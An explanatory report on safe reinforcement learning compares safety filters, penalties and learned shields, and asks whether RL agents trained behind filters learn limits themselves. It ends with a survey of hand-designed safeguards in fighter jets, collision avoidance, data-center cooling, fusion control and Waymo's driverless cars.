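Learned filters are a third option. Oh and colleagues needed one because their simulated car supplies more than 40 readings, too many to calculate the safe set exactly. They trained a network to estimate how well the car could avoid failure from each state, and a fallback policy that tries to avoid failure.

One filter relied on the network's estimate and intervened whenever it indicated danger. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either CPO or plain SAC on both tasks. The other filter simulated the fallback policy bringing the car to a stop, and it allowed no violations.

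The two filters differ in what happens when a network is wrong. If the danger estimate is too optimistic, the first filter lets the car drive into a wall. If the fallback policy drives badly, the simulated car fails to stop, and the second filter blocks an action that a better policy could have made safe. As long as the simulator is accurate, this mistake reduces the reward but doesn't cause a crash, because the filter checks the fallback plan in simulation before allowing the action.

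Stopping is not always safe. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) studied a pole on a cart and a simulated drone, both of which fail if the agent does nothing. They first trained a safety policy in simulation, along with safety critics, networks that predict how well that policy can prevent failure. A second policy then learned to reach goals, and the safety policy took over whenever the critics predicted too much risk. Because the critics estimated a range of outcomes instead of an average, the switch could depend on, for example, the worst tenth of outcomes. The method reduced mistakes to a minimum but has no formal guarantee.

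Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues pointed out that such critics can be wrong where the time needed to reach safety jumps suddenly. Suppose the delivery robot is 1 meter from the stairs. At 1.9 meters a second, it can brake to a stop in just under a second. At 2.1 meters a second, it will go over the edge, so the time it needs to reach safety is infinite. A neural network tends to give similar answers for similar inputs, so it is likely to predict that the faster robot will also stop in about a second. They added a second critic that estimates how close the system will come to failure, a quantity that changes more smoothly.

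*Recovery RL* (2020) compares two ways of using a learned estimate of danger. Its agents had a safety critic, trained in advance on recorded data, and a recovery policy that took over when the critic predicted a violation. Most of the competing methods, including Lagrangian ones, used the same critic, but only to influence the agent's training. The agents with the override did significantly better on every navigation task. On a task that involved pulling an object out from among others, they did better only when the recovery policy planned with a learned model of the environment, so the benefit of an override depends on how good its substitute actions are.

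The same work also tested the override on a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. The override again did significantly better than both an unconstrained agent and a Lagrangian one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) points out that such a critic learns in simulation from a policy that deliberately seeks violations, so its predictions may not fit the agent it later supervises in the real world.

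In all these cases, people had to define failure. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues, for example, supplied a function that is positive only in failed states and changes smoothly as the system approaches them. Supplying such a definition is much easier than calculating a safe set, which is where learning helps most with systems too large to design for by hand.

Some researchers try to learn the limit from people's behavior. Oh and colleagues cite work in which Robey and colleagues learned a barrier function from expert demonstrations. Another approach is to look for the rule that best explains why people passed up an easier or faster option. Suppose human couriers in the office building take the long route on all 20 trips. If they were free to take the faster route by the stairs, and normally chose the faster route nine times in ten, the chance of this would be 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion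 billion. If the stairs are off limits, the chance is 1. A program that compares rules by how well they predict the demonstrations will therefore select the rule that forbids the stairs.

It would reach the same conclusion if the couriers took the long way because they wanted to pass the coffee machine. The demonstrations also can't show exactly where the limit is. If nobody comes within two meters of the edge, a limit anywhere in those two meters fits equally well. Krasowski and colleagues warn of a similar problem with learning rewards from human feedback, since people find it hard to convey limits that apply rarely or only under certain conditions. Teaching that the landing is off limits only while the cleaners are using it would take many demonstrations at the right times.

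### How fair were the comparisons?

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tried to reproduce published results on safe reinforcement learning from the original code. They found three practices that favored the new methods. Some researchers gave only the safe agents easier starting positions. Some made ordinary agents carry on after a crash, so those agents also had to learn what to do in hopeless situations. Some tuned their own method but left the ordinary algorithm at its default settings. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these practices, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

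Similar problems affect some of the results above. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues started the filtered agents' training episodes only from states that the filter had certified, while the unfiltered agents could start in states where no action would keep them within the limits. This inflates the unfiltered agents' violations and wastes some of their training. The researchers disclosed this and tested the safe starts separately, finding that safe starts alone improved learning and the final return. Krasowski and colleagues found violation rates of around 95 percent for the unfiltered drones. This suggests that the drones left the safe region early and stayed outside, in which case one mistake could produce hundreds of violations.

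Oh and colleagues avoided the first two problems. All their agents started in safe positions, and a violation ended plain SAC's episode. Their filtered agents also used SAC, so the comparison with plain SAC is the most convincing part of the study. CPO was a weaker baseline, as its Safety Gym results had already shown. It also learns only from its newest experience, while SAC reuses old experience, which puts CPO at a disadvantage when training is this short.

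A bigger advantage is that the filters have more information about the system. Krasowski and colleagues built their drone's filter from its equations of motion and a known bound on the disturbances. Oh and colleagues' best filter could try out each action in a simulator before the car carried it out. A constrained agent normally gets neither. These experiments therefore partly measure the value of knowing how the system works. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) calls for benchmarks that give different kinds of methods this prior knowledge and measure how much data each one needs.

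Two comparisons are harder to dismiss on these grounds because both sides had the same warning. Haroon and colleagues penalized their Lagrangian agents using the same prediction that triggered the override, and most of the methods in *Recovery RL* shared one safety critic. The override still usually did better. This is reasonable evidence that overriding an agent in response to a warning works better than penalizing it, at least with the algorithms and amounts of training in these studies.

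Haroon and colleagues also tested what happens when the filter's model is wrong. They changed the mass of each system by up to 30 percent without updating the filter, and the agents remained stable. When the cart was 30 percent lighter than the model assumed, the override activated on 14 percent of steps and the average interval fell by 37 percent. A moderate error therefore reduced performance without making the agents unstable. But these were small systems close to a well-understood point of balance, and a filter's model of a robot in a crowded corridor could be wrong about much more than the robot's weight.

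If a filter blocks every action that would break a rule, a count of zero violations of that rule mainly confirms that the researchers programmed the filter correctly. The more informative measures are how much reward the agent earned and whether it broke any rules that the filter did not enforce. Oh and colleagues' count of zero also covers only the training of the car's main policy. The fallback policy had already learned to avoid failure by trial and error in the simulator, and the count leaves out any crashes from that stage, which would be harmless in a simulator but not on a real car.

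Haroon and colleagues say their count of zero violations holds "by construction", which is too strong. They proved only that, in a simplified linear model, the trusted controller never increases a combined measure of how far the system is from balance. They acknowledge in an appendix that this measure can fall while the tilt briefly grows. On the three-dimensional drone, even this proof did not apply at the interval they chose. The absence of violations is a measured result, and the Lagrangian agent matched it on the drone.

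### Which approach suits which problem

A model-based filter has the advantage when engineers can define the limit, measure the quantities it depends on, predict them a short time ahead and supply a safe fallback action. The pendulum, the small drones and the car that can stop all meet these conditions. The case for a filter is strongest when the agent has to train on a real machine, because the constrained agents in these experiments committed most of their violations during training. The case is weaker when the agent can finish training in a simulator and will face the same conditions afterward.

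Constrained learning has the advantage when nobody has a usable model of the dangers and violations do little damage. Krasowski and colleagues favor verified filters, but they agree that methods without guarantees have great potential in such settings, and that verified filters can't be used without such a model. Constrained learning also suits limits whose violations are easy to count but hard to predict, especially when there are many limits, as with the drone's limits on speed, angle and turning rate.

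A learned filter is most useful when there is a good simulator but the system has too many variables for an exact calculation. How far to trust the filter depends largely on whether another program can check its output. A car's filter can confirm in simulation that the car will stop. The drone that Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues studied has no safe state as simple as being stopped, so its safety depends on the critics being accurate.

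The delivery robot's owners could use all three: a filter based on braking distance for the stairs, a budget for scuffed walls and a learned filter for people walking through the building. People are the hardest case, because the robot cannot learn by bumping into them. The learned filter would have to train in simulation, with a check at every step that the robot can still stop in time.

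## Does an agent trained behind a shield learn the limit itself?

An agent trained behind a shield often doesn't learn the limit itself, because the shield can block every unsafe action during training without giving the agent a reason to prefer safe ones. Agents learn more of the limit when each intervention reduces their reward, but how much they learn depends on the task, the filter and the size of the penalty. This matters to the delivery robot's owners if they plan to run it without its braking filter, or if the filter could fail.

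### Why blocking an action may teach nothing

Suppose the robot reaches the top of the stairs and can either drive forward or turn left. Driving forward would take it over the edge, so if the robot proposes that, the shield turns it left instead, and the turn earns 5 points. If the training program credits those points to the action the robot proposed, "forward" and "left" are both worth 5, and training does not favor either. Alshiekh and colleagues, describing shields that correct an agent's choice, noted that if an unsafe action receives the reward of the safe one that replaced it, the agent "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions".

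An agent that is indifferent between the two actions will propose driving forward about half the time. Its safety record is perfect with the shield on, but without it the chance of surviving ten visits to the landing is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The odds could be even worse, because neural networks tend to generalize from one place to another. If driving forward earns reward in every corridor, the robot may favor it at the stairs too, and nothing that happens there will correct the habit. A robot that proposes "forward" nine times in ten would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of surviving ten visits.

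What the robot learns depends largely on how much reward the substitute action earns. If the shield stops the robot for a few seconds instead of turning it, driving forward earns less than turning left, so the robot will learn to turn. It learns this from the lost time, since it never experiences a fall. But a helpful substitute can have the opposite effect. If the robot often delivers to a desk beside the stairs, it may learn to approach at full speed and let the shield brake.

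Filters that choose the closest safe action have a related problem. If the highest safe speed is 0.8 meters a second, proposals of 0.9, 1.5 and 3 all become 0.8 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward that 0.9 was nearly right. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They compared two ways of training with such a filter. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, and the agent has to discover its effects by experience. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the training program calculates how changing the proposal would change the action carried out. At 1.5 meters a second, a slightly lower proposal still produces 0.8, so the calculated effect is zero and the policy gets no signal to slow down. Aliasing did more harm in the second method, but with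 suitable remedies that method matched or beat the first on a range of tasks.

The training program could instead credit the reward to the action carried out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends this for the network that predicts future reward, because otherwise the network learns outcomes for actions that were never carried out. But the data then contain no unsafe actions, so nothing in them discourages the agent from proposing one. The textbook warns that a policy trained this way may rely on the shield.

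### Charging the agent for interventions

The usual remedy is to subtract some reward whenever the filter intervenes. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that the best policy would then never propose an action that the filter corrects, because it could propose the corrected action itself, get the same result and avoid the penalty. In principle, even a tiny penalty breaks the tie between "forward" and "left".

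Real training rarely finds the best policy, so the form and size of the penalty matter. A flat penalty is the same for a proposal of 0.9 meters a second as for one of 3. If the penalty is the square of the correction, it is 0.01 points at 0.9, 0.49 at 1.5 and 4.84 at 3, so every small reduction in the proposed speed lowers it. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents with proportional penalties often outperformed those with flat penalties or none. Alshiekh and colleagues caution that even a penalized agent may keep some unsafe actions in its final policy.

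### 880 agents, with the filter on and off

Hamilton and colleagues tested whether agents come to depend on the filter by training 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups. The set-ups combined three tasks, two learning algorithms (PPO and SAC), four kinds of filter and several ways of using a filter in training. They then ran each trained agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. They called an agent dependent if its return and success rate dropped significantly without the filter.

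In the simplest task, the agent had to keep a pendulum near upright. In the other two, it had to dock one spacecraft with another, in either two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 meters away and had to come within 20 meters at less than 0.2 meters a second. On the way, it had to obey a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 meters a second at 100 meters to nearly 0.2 close to the target.

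The table shows results for PPO. The filter simulated a fallback controller taking over after the agent's action, and overrode the action if the fallback could not stay within the limits. The penalty applied to each intervention for agents trained with the filter, and to each violation for those trained without it.

| Task | Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Violations per run, filter off |
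|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Filter, no penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pendulum | Filter and penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Docking, two dimensions | Filter, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 |
| Docking, two dimensions | Filter and penalty | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
| Docking, two dimensions | Penalty, no filter | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Docking, three dimensions | Filter, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.44 | 152 |
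| Docking, three dimensions | Filter and penalty | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Docking, three dimensions | Penalty, no filter | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1 |

In two-dimensional docking, agents trained behind the filter with no penalty succeeded on 92 percent of runs with the filter on and 34 percent with it off. Without the filter, they committed 148 violations per run, compared with 144 for agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. The agents trained behind the filter had apparently learned nothing about the speed limit from it.

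Penalizing each intervention prevented dependence on the shield in three-dimensional docking but not in two-dimensional docking, where success still fell from 73 to 46 percent without the shield. The penalty may have been too small. Each intervention subtracted 0.001 points, so an agent lost about 0.11 points for the average of 108 interventions per run, while a successful docking earned at least 2. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

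A larger penalty may explain the better result in three dimensions. Agents trained there with the filter but no penalty for interventions averaged −33 points in tests with the filter on. Interventions and a crash could account for only a small part of that, so the filter must have let the spacecraft exceed the speed limit, which carried a penalty of at least 0.1 points per step. Agents trained with the intervention penalty probably also incurred the speeding penalty during training, and it was a hundred times the penalty for an intervention.

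The pendulum is a weak test because the reward already favored staying upright, and agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty also kept it upright on every run. Even so, PPO agents came to rely heavily on the filter when the training data recorded its actions in place of their own. With the filter off, their runs ended after an average of 65 of the 200 steps. PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by the agent's own policy, but the substituted actions came from the filter.

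A similar success rate with and without the shield doesn't prove that an agent has learned the limit. Hamilton and colleagues also tried a simpler filter that uses a formula for the safe set instead of a simulation. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained behind this filter with no penalty for interventions succeeded on 85 percent of runs with the filter on and 83 percent with it off. But with it off they committed 155 violations per run, so they had learned to dock without learning to keep to the speed limit. Agents trained behind the same filter with a penalty succeeded just as often with the filter off and committed about one violation per run. Hamilton and colleagues judged this kind of filter the best for training.

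Penalizing violations without using a filter was the most effective set-up overall, and agents trained this way were consistently among the best when tested without a filter. In the docking tasks, this comparison also reflects the size of the penalties, because the penalty for a violation was at least a hundred times the penalty for an intervention. Agents trained without a filter also had to break the limit to learn it. Where training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter and penalizing interventions.

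They concluded that training with a filter always carries some risk that the agent will become dependent on it, and that the random seed partly determines whether this happens. They found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC, but the SAC agents rarely docked even with the filter on, so their success rate had little room to fall. SAC agents trained with a filter and no penalty committed hundreds of violations per run once the filter was off.

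### How large a penalty?

In simulated drone experiments, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the penalty to the square of each correction times a weight. They varied the weight and tested the trained agents with and without the filter. The highest possible return was 250.

| Penalty weight | Return, filter on | Return, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
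| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The agents with a weight of 1 did best with the filter on and lost 85 percent of their return without it. They had presumably come to depend on its corrections to fly at all. At a weight of 10, the average return was the same either way, though results varied much more with the filter off. At a weight of 100, the return was about 12 points below the best result.

The return measures only how closely the drone follows its path, and part of that path lay outside the position limits. With the filter off, every group of agents broke the limits, although heavier penalties led to fewer violations. The equal returns at a weight of 10 therefore do not mean that the filter had become unnecessary. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing it even when training has penalized corrections.

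### Removing the filter on purpose

Some engineers train a policy with a filter that they plan to remove. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) did this in *CBF-RL* with a humanoid robot, whose limited computing power and noisy sensors make a filter hard to run. In simulation, a filter based on a control barrier function corrected the policy's actions, while an extra reward term favored actions that needed no correction. The researchers then ran the trained policy without the filter on a real Unitree G1 robot. It avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would have made an ordinary policy fail. Yang and colleagues say the policy "internalizes" the safety constraints.

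These trials are the best evidence here that an agent can learn a limit from a filter and keep to it after the filter is removed. The filter prevents disasters in training, and the reward term trains the policy not to need the filter. But the barrier function's guarantee applies to the filter, which the policy has only approximately learned to imitate. *HULK* (2026) uses a similar method for a humanoid that has to exert force with its body as it moves. One part of its reward is zero when the filter accepts a command and falls toward −1, before weighting, as the correction to the leg joints grows. A correction of half a radian gives about −0.63. The robot runs without the filter after training, and the paper states that the resulting policy does not inherit the filter's ideal guarantee.

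In this arrangement, people state the limit and a filter computes which actions risk violating it. The agent has learned the limit in the sense that its own choices now stay within it, but it learned from a mechanism that people designed.

### If the filter stays on

An agent that always runs behind a filter may not need to learn the limit. Oh and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, an agent that has no information about the limit can do as well as the best safe policy. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter φ, which turns a proposed action a in state s into the action φ(s, a) and meets two conditions:

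- φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

An action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the system in the largest possible safe set. The filter is least restrictive, meaning that it intervenes only when necessary.

The proof compares two problems. In one, the agent may choose only safe actions. In the other, it may propose anything, and the filter corrects it. The best value V(s) that an agent can get from a state behind the filter satisfies

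V(s) = the maximum, over all proposals a, of r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × the expected value of the next state

where r is the reward. As a runs through every possible proposal, φ(s, a) runs through all the safe actions and no others. The maximum is therefore the same as if the agent had chosen directly from the safe actions. Both problems have the same equation for V, and because that equation has only one solution, the best achievable value is the same in both.

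Suppose a robot at the top of the stairs earns 5 points for turning left and 3 for turning right, and driving forward is unsafe. If the filter replaces "forward" with "left", proposing "forward" also earns 5, as much as the best safe choice. Always proposing "forward" is therefore an optimal policy for the filtered problem, and a robot that follows it performs as well as any safe robot while the filter is on. If the owners turn the filter off, the robot drives down the stairs the first time it reaches them.

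Oh and colleagues emphasize that the theorem allows safety and performance to be completely separate. One team can build a filter, and others can train any number of policies behind it for different tasks without balancing reward against harm, as long as the environment and the definition of failure stay the same. The theorem can also be read to mean that the agent's own policy need not be safe at all. Some of the optimal policies propose only safe actions, but training does not favor them.

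The guarantee also requires that every run start in the safe set, that the environment not change, and that the same perfect filter be present both in training and afterward. It applies to what an agent achieves once it has learned as well as it can, so it does not guarantee fast learning. Real filters only approximate the perfect one, although those that Oh and colleagues tested on the simulated car still worked well.

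Training behind the filter can affect performance even when the filter stays on after training. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two simulated four-legged robots each try to reach the other's touchdown line on a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Agents trained behind a learned filter, with no penalty when it intervened, won 76.5 percent of their games and avoided safety violations in 90 percent.

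The researchers then added the same filter to four kinds of agents that had trained without it, including agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The filter made them safer by as much as 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by no more than about 7 points. None won more than 54 percent of its games. The agents kept proposing unsafe actions in some situations, and the filter's frequent corrections disrupted their play.

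Wu and colleagues say that the agents trained behind the filter learned to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. This is plausible even without a penalty for overrides, because an override at the wrong moment can lose a game. But it is unclear how much of the limit these agents learned. Wu and colleagues also observed that the policy did not have to learn to brake or steady the robot near danger, because the filter did so. Some of the skill of staying safe may therefore have remained in the filter. Testing these agents with the filter off would help show how much they learned, but they report no such test.

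### What would count as having learned the limit?

The delivery robot's owners could start by recording how often the filter changes the robot's actions. This test is safe because the filter stays on. If the filter changes nothing on a trip, the trip would have gone the same way without it. In Hamilton and colleagues' three-dimensional docking task, the filter intervened only about once in a thousand runs for agents trained with the penalty, so turning it off made little difference.

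A low rate of intervention is not enough where one mistake is fatal. A robot that proposes driving over the edge on one visit in a thousand would, without the filter, have a 99 percent chance of surviving ten visits but only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand. The owners would also need to compare it with a robot trained with no filter and no penalty because, as with the pendulum, the reward alone may be enough to keep a robot safe.

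Ordinary trips may also never bring the robot close enough to the edge to test it. A filter makes this worse by keeping the robot out of dangerous states during training. With the filter off, one small error can put the robot in a situation it has never encountered and may not know how to recover from. Tests in a simulator should therefore start the robot near the stairs at awkward speeds and angles, with the filter off, and count violations separately from deliveries.

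The final tests should also change the surroundings, because a penalty for interventions teaches the agent where the filter intervened, and the filter can be wrong. If the filter's braking model assumes a dry floor, a robot that learned perfectly from the filter will still brake too late on a wet one.

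## Which limits in working aircraft, cars and plants are designed by hand?

Engineers who build safety systems for real machines also have to work with imperfect models. In the best-documented systems, people wrote the limits by hand, and a separate mechanism often enforces the most important ones. Learned systems now handle much of the skilled control, such as keeping a robot on its feet or planning a car's path. These choices show what engineers and regulators were willing to trust, but they seldom show how much harm the safety systems prevent, because hardly anyone runs the same machine with and without its safety system to compare.

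| System | What is learned | What people designed | Who can override whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-collision avoidance on fighter jets | Nothing | The test for danger and the escape maneuver | The system overrides the pilot, and the pilot can override the system |
| ACAS X, which prevents midair collisions | Nothing in the main version | The costs and the model of how aircraft move | The system advises, and the pilot flies the maneuver |
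| Cooling in Google's data centers | Predictions of energy use and operating conditions | The operating limits | A local controller can reject commands, and operators can turn the AI off |
| Magnet control in a fusion experiment | The policy that shapes the plasma | The reward, the simulated limits and the start-up controller | A conventional controller hands over to the policy at a preset time |
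| Waymo's driverless taxis | Perception, prediction and path planning | Physical and legal limits, and the roads the cars may use | A checking layer can reject a path, and people can bar the cars from a type of road |

### A filter around a fighter pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops US fighter jets from flying into the ground. It acts as a filter on an unpredictable agent, the human pilot, and compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of its developers, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Hobbs and Li (2023) point out in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that it uses no machine learning.

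Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

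Hobbs and Li counted 13 pilots in 12 F-16s that the system had saved since late 2014. DefenceTalk reports that the US Air Force had 34 F-16 accidents of the kind it is designed to prevent between 1992 and 2004, before the system existed, with 24 deaths. A save is a judgment that the jet would otherwise have crashed, which is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious. But a count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so crash rates for jets with and without it would be better evidence. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that only about two thirds of F-16s had the system. That may make a comparison possible, although the two groups may differ in age and missions.

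The designers of the fighter jet's collision avoidance system ranked its main purpose, preventing collisions, last among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and Li explain that the system acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up, so that it rarely interrupts a mission. Pilots can override it, and in one study a pilot said that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn such a system off. An overcautious shield could therefore end up switched off on a fighter jet, whereas in simulation it lowers the agent's reward.

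The system also depends on its inputs, which include GPS and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. It would presumably not protect an aircraft from hitting a new radio mast that is missing from the database.

A more recent filter takes control gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of it on a modified F-16. The filter mixes the pilot's command with a backup maneuver, such as a return to level flight, according to a number λ that ranges from 0 (the pilot has full control) to 1 (the backup maneuver replaces the pilot's command). In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the filter kept the jet within its limits on altitude, location and g-force, even when the pilot tried to break them.

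This is good evidence that such filters can work on a full-size aircraft, but the sample is small. A filter that failed in one scenario in ten would still have a 23 percent chance of passing 14 in a row. The flights also tested the filter only with a human pilot, although its designers intend it for AI pilots too. A learning agent that trained against the filter for millions of steps might find weaknesses that a pilot would not find in five flights.

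### Certifying the monitor instead of the learner

In commercial aviation, regulators expect a failure that could destroy an aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can show this by test flights alone, because supporting the claim with 95 percent confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log that many hours. Engineers therefore have to analyze how the controller works, which is very difficult for a large neural network.

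The standards body ASTM's F3269-21 covers unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to verify in the usual way. Such a function can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, as long as engineers understand the monitor that filters its commands. This approach is called run-time assurance, or safety filtering, and Hobbs and Li describe the standard and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for it. They consider it the most likely route to certification until people can prove more about the networks themselves.

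Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor should increase confidence in a system, not make up for a main controller that nobody has reason to trust. Hobbs and Li noted in 2023 that aviation roadmaps for neural networks had focused on tasks such as machine perception, and that criteria for reinforcement learning still needed research.

Car standards allow a similar arrangement. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, lets engineers divide a strict requirement between two independent parts. A complex function then only has to meet ordinary quality standards if a separate monitor meets the strictest level. The parts must be independent because a fault in a shared camera, for example, could disable both. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a car failing to recognize what is in front of it.

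Standards like these record what experts will accept as evidence of safety. They favor hand-designed monitors largely because people can inspect them, so the standards are only indirect evidence that designed limits fail less often than learned ones.

### Limits that a computer worked out

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible midair collision and recommends a maneuver. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they instead wrote a model of how aircraft move and set penalties, with a very large one for a near-collision and small ones for alerting the pilot or reversing earlier advice. A computer then calculated which advice had the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stored the answers in a large table.

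People still specify the limit in ACAS X, but as a penalty, much like the delivery robot's penalty for falling. Computation replaced only their knowledge of which maneuver to recommend, which fits the narrower reading of Sutton's bitter lesson.

The table for the drone version, ACAS Xu, took up about two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totalling less than three megabytes, to imitate it. Hobbs and Li give this as an example of learning from answers that are already optimal. But imitation introduces errors, so *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked the networks with a proof program. It proved, for example, that one network would advise a sharp right turn whenever another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. It also found an input that made a network break another desired rule.

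A formal check can therefore find a mistake that ordinary testing might miss. But some of the checks took hours, even though these research networks had only 300 hidden units each and were far smaller than the models that drive cars.

### Learned control in plants

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned system that directly controls cooling equipment in Google's data centers, within limits that people set. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use. The AI picks the settings that should save the most energy while satisfying the operators' safety constraints. The data center's control system then checks the commands against a second set of constraints before carrying them out. Operators can switch from AI control back to the ordinary automatic rules at any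 time.

The system saved about 30 percent of cooling energy on average. The operators deliberately kept its limits narrow and accepted smaller savings. As with the aircraft, nobody ran the AI without those limits for comparison. The savings therefore show that learning can be useful within designed limits, but not how safe the AI would be without them.

A fusion experiment in Lausanne, Switzerland, gave learning a larger role. The TCV machine uses magnets to hold plasma, a very hot gas, away from its walls. Engineers normally design separate controllers for the plasma's position, shape and current. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these with one neural network that commanded all 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the chamber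 at once.

The network trained in a simulator on a reward that people had written, and a run ended with a penalty if the plasma reached a forbidden condition. In the real machine, a conventional controller started the plasma and then handed over to the network. After that, keeping the plasma away from those conditions depended largely on what the network had learned. That was a reasonable risk because a run on TCV lasts only a few seconds, and losing the plasma usually ruins just one experiment. Losing the plasma in a full-size reactor could damage the machine, so engineers would have more reason to keep a separate safeguard.

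### Where learning displaced hand design

Learned control has taken over from hand-designed control most clearly in walking robots. Engineers used to program four-legged robots with models of their bodies and rules for placing their feet, but these controllers tended to fail on mud, snow or loose stones. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in simulation and put it on a real robot, which completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people.

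This policy learned to avoid falling, which is a kind of limit. It received its desired speed and direction as commands, and separate low-level controllers turned its outputs into forces at the joints. A conventional filter would have been hard to add because a robot in mid-stride often can't safely stop, so any fallback controller would itself have to be good at keeping the robot upright. The humanoid built by Yang and colleagues also learned the limit in simulation. It trained behind a filter and then ran without it.

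Some car companies have moved in this direction too. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its old code with an end-to-end system, a single trained network that turns sensor readings into driving commands. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the older, modular approach was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult." The British company Wayve also trains a single model for the whole task and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities.

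Elluswamy's objection is about stating limits, which people did in every system above. A rule against hitting walls is easy to write, but it is much harder to write down when a car may cross the center line to get around a cyclist. Examples of good driving may convey that better than rules do.

### Waymo's learned driver and its backstop

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, combines the two approaches. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes learned models that merge camera, laser and radar readings, predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car. Waymo trains them partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator. On board the car, a separate layer checks each path the models generate.

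Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a layer of Waymo's driving system that compares every path with physical limits and traffic laws, and calls it a "hard backstop." Waymo rejects purely end-to-end driving because it is hard to understand how such a system makes decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate.

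But the checking layer is itself "AI-based," and Waymo lists reinforcement learning among its techniques. It is therefore at least partly a learned filter rather than the fully understood monitor that Hobbs and Li describe. It may also share some weaknesses with the driving system it checks. In Waymo's 2025 account, the component that generates paths also produces signals for checking them, so an error in how that component interprets the road could affect both the driving and the checking.

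By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction was 96 percent for injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent for rear-end injury crashes.

Waymo produced this comparison, and its human benchmark excludes freeways. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, however, the study found that Waymo's crash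 rate was higher than that of human drivers.

Together, these figures are strong evidence that the whole system causes fewer injuries than human drivers on city streets. They cannot show how much the learned driver, the checking layer, the maps and the extra sensors each contribute. Comparing Waymo with Tesla or Wayve would not isolate these contributions either, because the companies' cars differ in their sensors, routes and human supervision.

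### School buses and closed lanes

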